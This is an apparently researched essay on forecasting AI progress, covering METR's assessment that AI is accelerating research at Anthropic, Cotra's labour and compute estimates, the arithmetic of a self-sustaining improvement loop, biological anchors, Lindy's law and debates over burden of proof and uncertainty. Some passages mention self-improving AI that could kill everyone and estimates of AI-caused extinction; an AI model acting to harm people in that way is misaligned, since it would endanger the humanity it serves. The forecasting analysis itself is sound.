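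That reasoning works against one-off causes but is weaker against inputs that have kept growing faster than before. If Anthropic hired more people every quarter and gave them ever more compute for experiments, progress could stay fast without much help from AI. Its revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first quarter of 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, so it could have afforded to do this. The finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can run many more experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster. METR saw the staff and compute figures and still favoured AI as the main cause, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

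Under the terms of METR's access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on what was missing. The redactions cover most of the reasoning behind the 80% and the analysis of several possible obstacles. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

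His reason is plausible, but the public still has to trust METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. The article also reports that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its research is speeding up. But METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic, which had said in August that its models hadn't reached its threshold for dramatically accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

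The redacted evidence is hard to interpret even for people who can see it. METR says much of it had several plausible readings, and that its own staff disagreed. This is a reason to treat the 80% as an informed judgement and to put more weight on the 1.9, which at least comes from a defined calculation.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) calculates the researchers' speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is on METR's staff but didn't work on the report or see the unredacted version.

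Suppose compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If total growth doubles from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds of the growth, algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times, since AI may not have caused all of the speed-up.

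Research needs both labour, L, and compute for experiments, X. Cotra uses a formula in which they matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ L^0.5 × X^0.5

With X unchanged, doubling the rate requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. She then raises the estimate for tripling to about ten, because a company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster. Keeping up the new pace requires still more labour every month. If AI made researchers ten times as fast and then stopped improving, progress would gradually slow.

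In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. But Infobae reports that METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's productivity isn't the same as a whole company's.

Cotra's figure of ten also depends heavily on the exponent of 0.5, which she chose for simplicity. Tripling algorithmic progress takes about five times as much labour if labour's exponent is 0.7, but 39 times as much if it is 0.3. The agreement between ten and twelve is therefore only weak evidence for either figure.

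Todd had done a similar calculation a few months earlier. He thought AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Claude Mythos Preview's jump in ability. The two conclusions can both be right, since Mythos Preview came out in the spring and METR attributed more of the acceleration to AI as the year went on.

### Can the loop keep itself going?

After the pace of progress doubles, it could speed up further or slow down. Suppose AI systems eventually do all the research and compute stays fixed. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency then multiplies the amount of AI research by some factor m, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. It also uses up easy ideas, so the next doubling requires k times as much research. The next doubling therefore takes k/m times as long as the last.

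Progress speeds up only if m is larger than k. If m is 2 and k is 1.5, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, as in the steepening curve behind *AI 2027*. If the first takes four months, all the doublings together would fit into 16 months unless something outside the calculation intervened. If m is 2 and k is 3, the doublings take 4, 6, 9 and 13.5 months, and progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

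Economists have measured something like k in other fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that keeping up Moore's law had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad relies on such findings to argue that each improvement an AI makes to itself is likely to be harder than the last. He also argues that people who predict runaway growth haven't shown why AI would be an exception.

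Over roughly 42 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore took about 15% more research than the one before, so k was only about 1.15. An AI system whose research output rose by more than 15% with each doubling could have sustained an accelerating loop in that field, if research were all it needed. Returns fell much more sharply in the US economy as a whole. Nobody has a reliable k for AI algorithms, so Thorstad's examples are a good reason to reject the assumption that self-improvement must accelerate, but they don't show that it can't accelerate.

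The Anthropic findings are relevant to both factors. METR's researchers had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because of falling returns and the need for compute, but most of them now think it has happened. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he now thinks better AI adds much more research labour than he had believed, since about two years' worth of progress on the index was enough to produce a large increase. He changed his mind only slightly about whether that labour can make up for limited compute. The doubling of progress is evidence against the view that extra labour hardly helps without faster growth in compute, but it doesn't test whether a shortage of compute will stop the speed-up at several times today's pace.

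Davidson also considers whether AI may have contributed less than METR thinks. If so, either other inputs grew faster or the same research effort is producing more progress than expected. The second explanation would also make a self-sustaining loop more likely. He concludes that an accelerating loop has become more likely but "could still go either way."

This is a fair reading of one year's evidence from one company. But people still direct the research at Anthropic, so we can't infer from its results what would happen if AI did nearly all of the labour. The missing compute analysis matters most here, because a compute limit that hardly affects a company working at twice its old pace could stop it from reaching ten times that pace.

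### One wrong number in a careful model

The best-known forecast based on the causes of progress is Cotra's 2020 report, usually called "biological anchors." Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. Her lowest anchor was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, about 10^24 operations, and her highest was all the computation done by nervous systems during evolution, about 10^41. She gave most weight to estimates in between. She then projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when a company could afford the training compute. Her median date was about 2050.

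The anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so the choice of weights matters as much as the choice of starting year does for METR's trend. Yudkowsky criticized the anchors themselves in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use resources very differently, so the amount a brain uses doesn't tell us how much an AI will need, which depends on how the AI works. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison between brains and computers in 1988 and expected human-level machines by about 2010.

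In a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, the blogger Scott Alexander found that much of it had held up well and that one misjudged parameter caused most of the error. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Epoch AI later estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the AI needs a million times as much effective compute as today's largest model, which is 20 doublings, and that training compute doubles every year. If better algorithms halve the compute required every two and a half years, they add 0.4 doublings a year, and the 20 doublings take about 14 years. If they halve it every eight months, they add 1.5 doublings a year, and the 20 doublings take 8 years. An error in the rate of algorithmic progress alone could therefore put the forecast off by about six years.

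Nobody can score Cotra's median for certain before 2050, and by 2022 she had moved it to about 2040. But her forecast has an advantage over a plain trend line because she stated each assumption separately, so others could find and replace any that were wrong. The disagreement with Yudkowsky is harder to settle this way, because a correct figure for algorithmic progress wouldn't show that the brain was the right guide to how much compute an AI needs.

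### The trend inside the causal model

The AI Futures Project's current model also mixes measurement with judgement, because someone has to decide how much effective compute would automate a job. At first the group set this level using METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that this method has "huge weaknesses." They don't know what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

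In spring 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary for the automation of coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly for this reason and partly because he and Lifland had also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time.

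By August the group preferred to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers. A speed-up of one means no help, so they subtract one, estimate how fast the remainder doubles, and extend that trend until AI could replace the engineers. This measure is closer to what they want to predict, but the method is still an extrapolation, and its starting data are less reliable than METR's tests because companies rarely measure the speed-up well.

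METR's report then changed the group's forecast sharply. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect one in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which they place five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

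The group had good reason to change its forecast, since it had expected much less acceleration. But the new date depends on an 80% figure that METR itself calls highly uncertain, and on a loop whose strength nobody has measured. The group also published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it doubted that they would change the main conclusions. A causal model that uses test scores to predict how much research AI can do will also be wrong if Naam is right that ability at real tasks is growing much more slowly than the scores.

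### When to depart from the trend

A forecaster should use a causal model instead of the trend when an important input has changed, or is about to, and separate evidence shows how much progress depends on that input. A large cut in spending on data centres would meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, as the gap between the doubling times of 9.7 and 14 months shows. But both are longer than seven months, so the forecaster would have good reason to expect slower growth before test results confirmed it.

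Over one year, the correction would make little difference. Starting from 16 hours, the old trend gives 52 hours a year later, and halved compute growth gives 29 to 38. These forecasts differ by less than the threefold error we should expect from a one-year extrapolation. After five years, however, the old trend's forecast is 5 to 20 times as high as the corrected ones, so ignoring the slowdown would be a serious mistake.

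Feedback from AI is harder to account for because the data already include some of it. If AI helped to shorten the horizon's doubling time to 3.6 months, a forecaster who halves that figure to allow for AI's help counts the same effect twice. To depart from the recent trend, a forecaster needs evidence that AI's help will keep growing faster than the research gets harder. METR's report makes this more plausible, so a forecast for 2028 or later should give more weight to very fast progress than a plain trend line does, although the published evidence can't support a particular faster rate.

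Modellers can also test a causal model with a hindcast. For example, they could give it only the inputs known at the end of 2023 and check whether it forecasts 2026 more accurately than a plain exponential. A model that does worse may still describe real causes, but its estimates of their effects aren't yet good enough to replace the trend.

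## Must someone who rejects a projected rate offer another one?

A critic who thinks METR's doubling time is badly supported may conclude that we should ignore it. Forecasters often reply that the critic has a growth rate in mind too, because any opinion about when AI will reach a certain level implies one. This reply works against people who name a date, but less well against those who say only that a forecast lacks support.

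### The growth rate implied by a date

Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or seven doublings. Someone who expects AI systems to reach a one-year horizon only in 2050 therefore expects seven doublings in 24 years, or one every 3.4 years. The table shows the same calculation for other dates.

| Date of a 2,000-hour horizon | Time per doubling | Compared with four months |
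|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 3.4 months | slightly faster |
| 2030 | 6.9 months | 1.7 times as long |
| 2035 | 15.5 months | 4 times as long |
| 2050 | 3.4 years | 10 times as long |
| 2100 | 10.6 years | 32 times as long |

A newer starting point makes little difference. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 takes 5.6 doublings, so reaching 2,000 hours at the start of 2050 would mean one doubling about every 4.1 years.

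Anyone who holds the 2050 date must therefore expect growth in the time horizon to slow sharply, or think the horizon is weak evidence about the AI they have in mind. If the horizon kept doubling every four months until 2050, it would double another 72 times and end up hundreds of millions of times as long as the age of the universe.

Someone who expects a slowdown can point to the cost of training runs or the time it takes to build power stations. Someone who doubts that the time horizon is a good measure can quote METR, which calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work. In follow-up research, METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program.

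But the implied rate is only an average. The horizon could double every four months until the spring of 2027, stay at 128 hours for more than twenty years, and then resume its old pace. It would reach 2,000 hours in 2050 without ever growing at a rate of one doubling every 3.4 years. Someone who expects this has a view about when progress will stop and restart, which a single growth rate would not describe.

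The calculation also requires a definite milestone. AI researchers' median date of 2047 was for machines that outperform people at every task, and nobody knows what time horizon that would require. If it required 200,000 hours, or a century of work, getting there by 2050 would take 13.6 more doublings, one every 21 months. That is about five times the recent doubling time, so a 2050 date would still imply a large slowdown, though only half as large.

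### Alexander's dilemma

In May 2026, Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* challenged people who answer every AI forecast by saying that all exponentials eventually become S-curves. He agrees that they do, but that doesn't establish when growth will level off, and forecasters who tried to predict the timing have often put the plateau too early.

He thinks the best way to predict a plateau is to understand the process driving the growth. We can forecast when an epidemic will slow if we know how fast the disease spreads, how often people recover and how many can still catch it. For AI, forecasters know what data centres cost and how long they take to build. They are less sure how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, and they don't know why adding compute improves models so regularly or whether it will keep doing so.

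Alexander therefore gives two options to anyone who claims that AI will never reach some alarming level. They can model what drives progress, with figures for data centres and algorithms, and explain where existing models such as the AI Futures Model go wrong. Or they can treat AI as a black box, but then he asks why they don't use Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it already has.

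Several doubters have taken the first option. *METR Time Horizons*, the LessWrong post about tenfold yearly growth, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of companies' compute. The post still gives a median of three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can. So someone can reject the recent growth rate and still expect AGI soon. Ge and colleagues offered a rival curve that was definite enough to be proved wrong, and new models soon exceeded it.

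Naam proposes judging AI progress by agents' success on real work inside companies instead. This measure has its own growth rate. On tasks that take people two to four hours, OpenAI found that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The success rate can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%, but the odds of success can keep growing. They rose from 0.30 to 0.85, or 2.9-fold in seven months. If they kept growing at that rate, agents would succeed at 80% of these tasks by about August 2027. Critics who prefer this measure can reject METR's doubling time, but they still have to decide whether to extend the new trend.

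### Where the 22% comes from

For people who treat the trend as a black box, Alexander applies Lindy's law. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old, and calculates a 22% chance that it will end within two years.

To derive this figure, suppose a trend is now T years old and will last D years in all. If we are equally likely to be looking at it at any point in its life, the fraction that has already passed, T/D, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next t years if D is less than T + t, which means that more than T/(T + t) of its life has passed. The chance of this is

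1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

With T = 7 and t = 2, the result is 2/9, or 22%.

The chance is one half when t equals T, so the trend's median remaining life equals its present age. A seven-year-old trend has a 41% chance of lasting another ten years, 6.5% of lasting another hundred and 0.7% of lasting another thousand. These chances fall so slowly that the mean remaining life is infinite. Alexander writes "on average" when he introduces the law and "median" when he explains it, but only "median" is correct.

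The result depends on when the trend began, and Alexander admits that people choose 2019 somewhat arbitrarily. The table adds two other reasonable start dates: 2012, when a large neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and around the start of 2024, when METR's trend became steeper.

| Starting year | Age when Alexander wrote | Chance of ending within 2 years | Within 5 years |
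|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 years | 12.5% | 26% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| 2024 | about 2.5 years | 44% | 67% |

Alexander's own wording favours the last row. He says that for a trend we know nothing about, the median time until it changes shape is the time since its last change. Growth in the time horizon sped up around 2024, so we should count from then, which makes the chance of another change within two years 44% instead of 22%. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic sped up again after October 2025, we should count from that later change for Anthropic.

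The trend can also change shape by speeding up, as it did in 2024. Even if we accept the 22%, it is the chance that the present trend stops describing the data for any reason, not the chance of a plateau. We can't use Lindy's law to divide it between faster and slower growth.

The starting date matters less when forecasting whether the trend will last the seven doublings needed to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours. A trend measured from 2019 is older, so it should last longer by Lindy's law, but it is also slower. At one doubling every 196.5 days, seven doublings take about 3.8 years, and a seven-year-old trend has a 65% chance of lasting that long. A trend measured from 2024 needs just 2.3 years, but its chance of lasting that long is 52%. Either way, someone who knew nothing else would think the trend slightly more likely than not to reach 2,000 hours. Those odds don't justify confidence in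 the trend, but they justify even less confidence that AI won't reach 2,000 hours before 2050.

### Does a trend's age show how long it will last?

The law is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians used to guess how long shows would run. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the formula in *Nature* in 1993. He had thought of it in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the time of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the Wall in the middle half of its life. In that case, it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

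The rule's predictions have a 50% chance of being right, so we should expect them to be wrong about half the time. Suppose a show runs for 100 days, and someone predicts every day that it will last at least as long again. The prediction is right for the first 50 days and wrong for the last 50. The common objection that the rule must eventually fail for every show is therefore mistaken. On the day a show closes, the rule still predicts that it is only halfway through its run, but this is one of the errors we should expect.

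But the physicist Carlton Caves argued in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that this success is less useful than it looks. The rule works for someone who arrives on a random day and doesn't know how long the show has been running. Once they know its age, they should start from what they already believed about how long such shows last and rule out every length shorter than that age. Having arrived at a random time gives them no further information about how long the show will last.

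Caves gives the example of a woman celebrating her 50th birthday. By Gott's rule, she has a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. We know these figures are absurd because we know how long people live. In another example, an excited atom has the same chance of decaying in the next minute however long ago it became excited, so its age doesn't help predict when it will decay.

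The radioactive atom, whose chance of decaying doesn't depend on its age, is a serious problem for applying Lindy's law to technology. If every improving technology had a 10% chance of stalling each year, one that had improved for 30 years would still have a 10% chance of stalling in the next year, but Lindy's law gives 1/31, or about 3%. Age is informative only if some technologies tend to keep improving for longer than others and we don't know which kind we have. A long run of improvement is then evidence that we have one of the more durable ones. If we start by treating every possible rate of stalling as equally likely, we get exactly Lindy's law.

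Caves returned to the rule in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) and said that anyone using it must first believe that the probability of each total length T is proportional to 1/T². The chance of lasting longer than T is then proportional to 1/T, so something of age T has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting t more years, as in Gott's rule. This starting belief has no time scale, so it treats days, years and centuries alike. Caves accepts the rule as the best available guess when we can't identify a time scale, but he thinks we usually can.

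Caves also challenged Gott to bet on the rule. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and found six that were over ten years old. For each of the six, he offered to pay Gott $2,000 if the dog lived to twice its age, and Gott would pay him $1,000 if it didn't. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance, so Gott should have expected to gain $3,000 on average from the six bets. Gott refused, saying that he didn't bet and that his rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six dogs had died. It was already clear that a 12-year-old dog is unlikely to reach 24, but Gott's reply supports Caves's main point, because Gott had often applied the rule to single cases whose age he knew.

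We can identify some time scales in AI progress. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from about $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in the spring of 2026, or roughly 6.7-fold a year. At that pace, it would exceed the world economy's current annual output, about $111 trillion, in a little over four years. Lindy's law gives this three-year-old trend a 41% chance of lasting that long, which is too high given the size of the world economy.

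The time horizon has no such obvious limit, since the size of the economy doesn't cap the length of tasks AI can complete. But growing budgets for training compute have supported the trend so far, and they can't triple every year for long. Someone who knows this knows too much about AI to treat it as a black box. So Lindy's law is most useful as a check on people who claim to know nothing about AI yet feel sure that the trend is about to end.

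### Who has the burden of proof?

Alexander puts the burden of proof on the doubter. Many people would put it on the forecaster, since the claim that AI will soon transform the world is the more surprising one. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, calls this a very reasonable first reaction and says he once shared it. He then tries to work out how large the burden is.

He turns the feeling that a claim is "too wild" into a starting probability before looking at the detailed evidence. If a founder says her company will be the next Google, we think of the huge number of companies that weren't. She can still persuade us, but only with evidence that her company differs from the rest.

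For AI, one possible starting point is the number of centuries. Karnofsky gives a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. If there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 human centuries in all, a century picked at random has between a 0.001% and a 0.1% chance of being the most important. To get from 0.1% to 15%, we need evidence about 180 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Starting from 0.001%, we would need evidence 100 times stronger than that.

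The burden is much lighter if we start from the history of AI research. Karnofsky describes an Open Philanthropy report about a hypothetical person who has lived in isolation since the field began in 1956. Each year, this person learns only how much effort people have put into AI and that they haven't yet succeeded. As of 2021, the report's best guess for such a person was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. To get from 8% to an even chance, someone needs only evidence that is about 12 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't.

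The factors of 180 and 12 concern different claims, so we can't compare them directly. But they show that a demand for "extraordinary evidence" has no definite meaning until someone gives a starting probability. As with Hanson's growth modes, that probability depends on the reference class. Karnofsky thinks the present century is plainly unusual, because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and because people began trying to build AI only recently.

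The isolated observer also creates a difficulty for Alexander, because we can apply Lindy's law to the 70 years in which researchers have failed to build AGI as well as to the seven years in which AI has improved quickly. Applied to the 70 years, it gives a median date of 2096 for AGI and only a 26% chance of AGI by 2050. Someone who treats AI as a black box has no reason to prefer one record to the other. Both results can be right only if AI systems could complete tasks that take people a year and still fall well short of AGI.

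The result changes again if we measure effort instead of time. Open Philanthropy's report also counts researchers' working time and computing power. By those measures, the coming decades contain a large share of all the effort ever made, even if people have been working towards AI for 10,000 years. This makes early success more plausible. But Lindy's law, measured in the same way, makes the current trend look likely to change soon. If training compute grows fourfold a year, companies will use as much in the next six months as in all the years before. The chance that the trend changes is then one half within six months and 94% within two years. We can't determine from the law whether to measure a trend's age in years or in computing power.

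Karnofsky also considers the objection that AI enthusiasts have predicted a breakthrough many times and have always been wrong. He replies that expectations of human-level AI were probably too high between 1956 and 1973, but that few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility afterwards. The next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercial software for narrow purposes. One period of over-optimism is a reason for caution, but it isn't enough to conclude that such forecasts always fail.

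Karnofsky finds the slow growth of the world economy more persuasive. It makes him especially sceptical of forecasts that transformative AI will arrive by 2036, though he still puts the chance of that at more than 10%.

His most general argument is that many "too wild" reactions would lead people to dismiss great changes at any time in history. If some people do live in the most important century, a rule that reliably leads them to think otherwise is dangerous. This is a good argument for looking at the evidence, but it doesn't support any particular forecast, because most people who have thought they lived at a turning point were wrong.

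### Is extrapolation without an explanation "mysticism"?

Some critics object to any forecast that extends a trend without explaining its cause. One of them called this "mysticism" in an online argument about Anthropic's revenue in May 2026. He argued that such forecasters admit they don't know what is happening or why, yet claim to know what will happen next. He gave the example of a car that has travelled 100 metres towards a wall and is now 10 metres from it. Nobody would use Lindy's law to predict that the car will travel another 100 metres. He also pointed out that if a chain of sandwich shops kept growing at its recent 15% a year, its revenue would eventually overtake the present output of the United States. That would take a little over 60 years, not the 30 he calculated, but nobody expects it to happen at all.

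Both examples show that we should use what we know about causes and limits, but not that a trend is worthless to someone who knows of no limit ahead. In tests by Farmer and Lafond, a simple formula with no account of causes forecast the costs of 53 technologies, and its errors grew at a predictable rate. A method whose errors have been measured is not mysticism, even if nobody can fully explain why it works. Extrapolating the sandwich shops' growth would probably do well in such a test too, since about 15% is a sensible forecast for their next year.

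Defenders of extrapolation add that causal forecasts have a bias of their own. A forecaster who reasons only from known causes can see where today's methods will run out but can't account for methods that nobody has invented yet, and so will tend to overestimate the obstacles. This would explain why experts kept predicting that solar power was about to level off. But the argument has limited force because it applies to any trend, including those that did stop. Someone who in 2009 had extrapolated Spain's past economic growth would have been badly wrong about the next ten years.

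The charge is strongest when a forecaster treats the projected endpoint as evidence. Suppose someone argues that Anthropic's revenue will reach trillions of dollars, that only AGI could earn so much, and that AGI is therefore coming. The revenue figure depends on growth continuing, and if only AGI could sustain that growth for long enough, the argument is circular. A long extrapolation of the time horizon can go wrong in the same way, because the projected part of the curve adds no evidence beyond what past growth provides about how AI systems have improved.

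### Yudkowsky declines to give a date

People who expect fast progress can also face demands for a number. In his 2008 exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky wouldn't give a date or a doubling time for self-improving AI. He said it had never occurred to him that his theory ought to produce numbers. He doubted that even perfect reasoning would let him predict how long an AI would take to solve a problem. When readers objected, he asked whether he should pretend to know when AI would start to improve itself.

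One reader complained that predictions without dates can't fail. If nobody has copied a human mind into a computer by 2060, someone who predicted that people would one day do so can say that it hasn't happened yet. This complaint is fair to the claim that self-improving AI will come eventually, but less fair to Yudkowsky's main claim, which was only that progress would speed up if AI systems did the engineers' work a million times faster. We could check that claim without a date by waiting until such systems existed and seeing whether progress sped up.

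Another reader made a stronger objection. Yudkowsky believed that self-improving AI could kill everyone, and someone who expects such AI next year should act very differently from someone who expects it in 2100. He had to decide what to work on and how urgently, so his choices would reflect some view of the timing even if he never stated it.

A third reader suggested a thought experiment to find out what that view was. You have a million valuable tokens to divide among the next 100 years, and when AI reaches an agreed milestone, you get the tokens you put on that year. Each extra token is worth a little less to you than the one before, so you don't want to put them all on the year you think most likely. If their value rises with the logarithm of their number, your best choice is to give each year a share equal to the probability you assign it. A person who puts 200,000 tokens on the 2030s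 thinks the milestone has a 20% chance of coming in that decade.

Someone who claims to have no idea might put 10,000 tokens on every year, which is still a forecast. It gives a 10% chance in each decade and an even chance within 50 years. The only way to avoid giving probabilities is to refuse to divide the tokens, which is reasonable in a discussion but often impossible for someone with a decision to make.

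### Criticising a forecast and acting on one

An auditor who finds that a company counted the same sale twice can show that its profit figure is wrong without knowing the true profit. The company can't defend its figure by pointing out that she has no better one. Similarly, titotal could show that the original *AI 2027* curve gave an early date almost regardless of how capable AI was, without saying when AI would automate coding.

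The philosopher John Pollock called this kind of objection an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the conclusion is false. Witkin's complaint that METR timed a small and biased sample of people is undercutting. Naam's evidence that AI agents improve more slowly on real tasks is rebutting, because it supports a slower rate.

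Critics go wrong when they treat an objection to one projected rate as support for a slower one. If METR's measurements were worthless, we would have to go back to whatever we believed before we saw them. Witkin was consistent about this. When a reader asked him how far METR's graph should change our views, he answered that it shouldn't change them at all. But worthless measurements wouldn't show that AI progress is slow. Someone who moves from "the four-month doubling time is unsupported" to "AI won't matter much before 2050" has made a forecast of their own, and they need to give it the same kind of support that they demanded from METR.

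People who have to act need some view of the rate, but a rough one is often enough. Suppose a government can spend $10 million on preparations that would prevent $100 million of damage if AI systems reach a one-year horizon within three years. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of reaching that horizon in time is above 10%. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would have to double about every 5.2 months. Officials therefore need to judge only whether there is more than a 10% chance that doublings will average 5.2 months or less for the next three years, without having to choose between doubling times of four months and seven.

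A critic who convinces them that METR's estimate is weak may lower that chance from 50% to 20%, but they should still spend the money. If they don't, they are acting as if the chance were below 10%, even if no one has argued for that. If the preparations cost $60 million instead, an official who approves them is assuming a chance above 60%, so it would be fair to ask for much better evidence of rapid growth.

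Bets work the same way. The critic who complained of mysticism offered to bet that Anthropic's yearly revenue rate would be below $200 billion on 1 June 2027, a threshold roughly in line with the recent trend. To make that bet at even odds, he only had to think the chance of reaching $200 billion was under one half. He didn't need his own growth rate, but he still had to estimate a probability, which some people say they can't do for AI.

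## What follows from saying that nobody knows how fast AI will progress?

People who say that nobody knows how fast AI will progress can mean different things. Some mean that a forecast deserves wide error bars. Others mean that the evidence doesn't support even a rough probability. And some conclude that we should carry on as if nothing unusual will happen.

The advice to carry on as usual doesn't follow from either of the other claims. Wide error bars allow for very fast progress as well as very slow. And if the evidence supports no probability, it doesn't support the low probability of rapid change that people assume when they carry on.

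### Cowen's case for going ahead

The economist Tyler Cowen made a well-known appeal to uncertainty in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He was writing mainly about the results of AI progress, including the possibility that AI wipes out humanity, rather than its speed. He thinks nobody is good at predicting the long-term or even medium-term results of a radical new technology. When printing began, for example, nobody really knew what changes it would bring. He responds to predictions of disaster with "radical agnosticism," which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely, and he concludes that we should "take the plunge."

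Cowen thinks most living Americans have spent their lives fairly safe physically and without any radical change in technology, and that AI is about to end this. He supports research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it. He also grants that we can predict the short term, though imperfectly, so his agnosticism doesn't rule out a forecast of next year's time horizon.

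He considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replies that we can't stay on the ground, because the calm of recent decades is ending anyway. The remaining question is whether we get anything in return for the upheaval. AI could make intelligence much more widely available, help with other threats to human survival and prolong American leadership. He sees no prospect of international cooperation, so he expects waiting would only give China more influence over how AI turns out.

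This is an argument about the alternatives, and it could be right even if AI is very dangerous. But it requires forecasts. Cowen predicts that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, that countries won't cooperate, and that a society that does nothing will quite possibly get nothing in return. These are medium-term predictions, which he says nobody can make. Even if change is unavoidable, people can still influence how fast AI develops.

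Cowen also argues that people who debate AI for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easy to describe and it is hard to explain how a complicated future would hold together. If he is right, we should discount alarming forecasts somewhat. But the reason would be that the arguments are biased toward pessimism, which doesn't follow from uncertainty alone.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

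Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, so he also thought that humanity would probably survive, but he objected to treating uncertainty as a reason to think so.

Alexander considered several ways to complete Cowen's argument and tested them on an imaginary hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We might start from a low base rate, since none of the hundred or so major inventions so far has killed everyone. But Alexander could answer that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a base rate near 100%. His count is loose, because nobody knows whether each later human species wiped out the one before. It still shows that we have to argue for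 one base rate over another, as in the earlier disputes over reference classes.

We might instead list a hundred things the aliens could do and give each a 1% chance. Anyone could then lower the estimated danger by adding more harmless possibilities. Or we might ignore a danger until someone proves it. Alexander compares this with early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, though there was also no evidence that it didn't.

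Alexander recommends giving a statement a 50% chance if we are totally uncertain about it, but this rule has the same weakness as counting scenarios. Suppose someone who knows nothing about AI wonders whether the best time horizon will pass a working month within one year. The rule gives this a 50% chance, and it gives the same chance for two years and for ten. All three can be right only if there is no chance that it happens between the end of the first year and the end of the tenth, which is too specific a belief for someone who knows nothing about AI.

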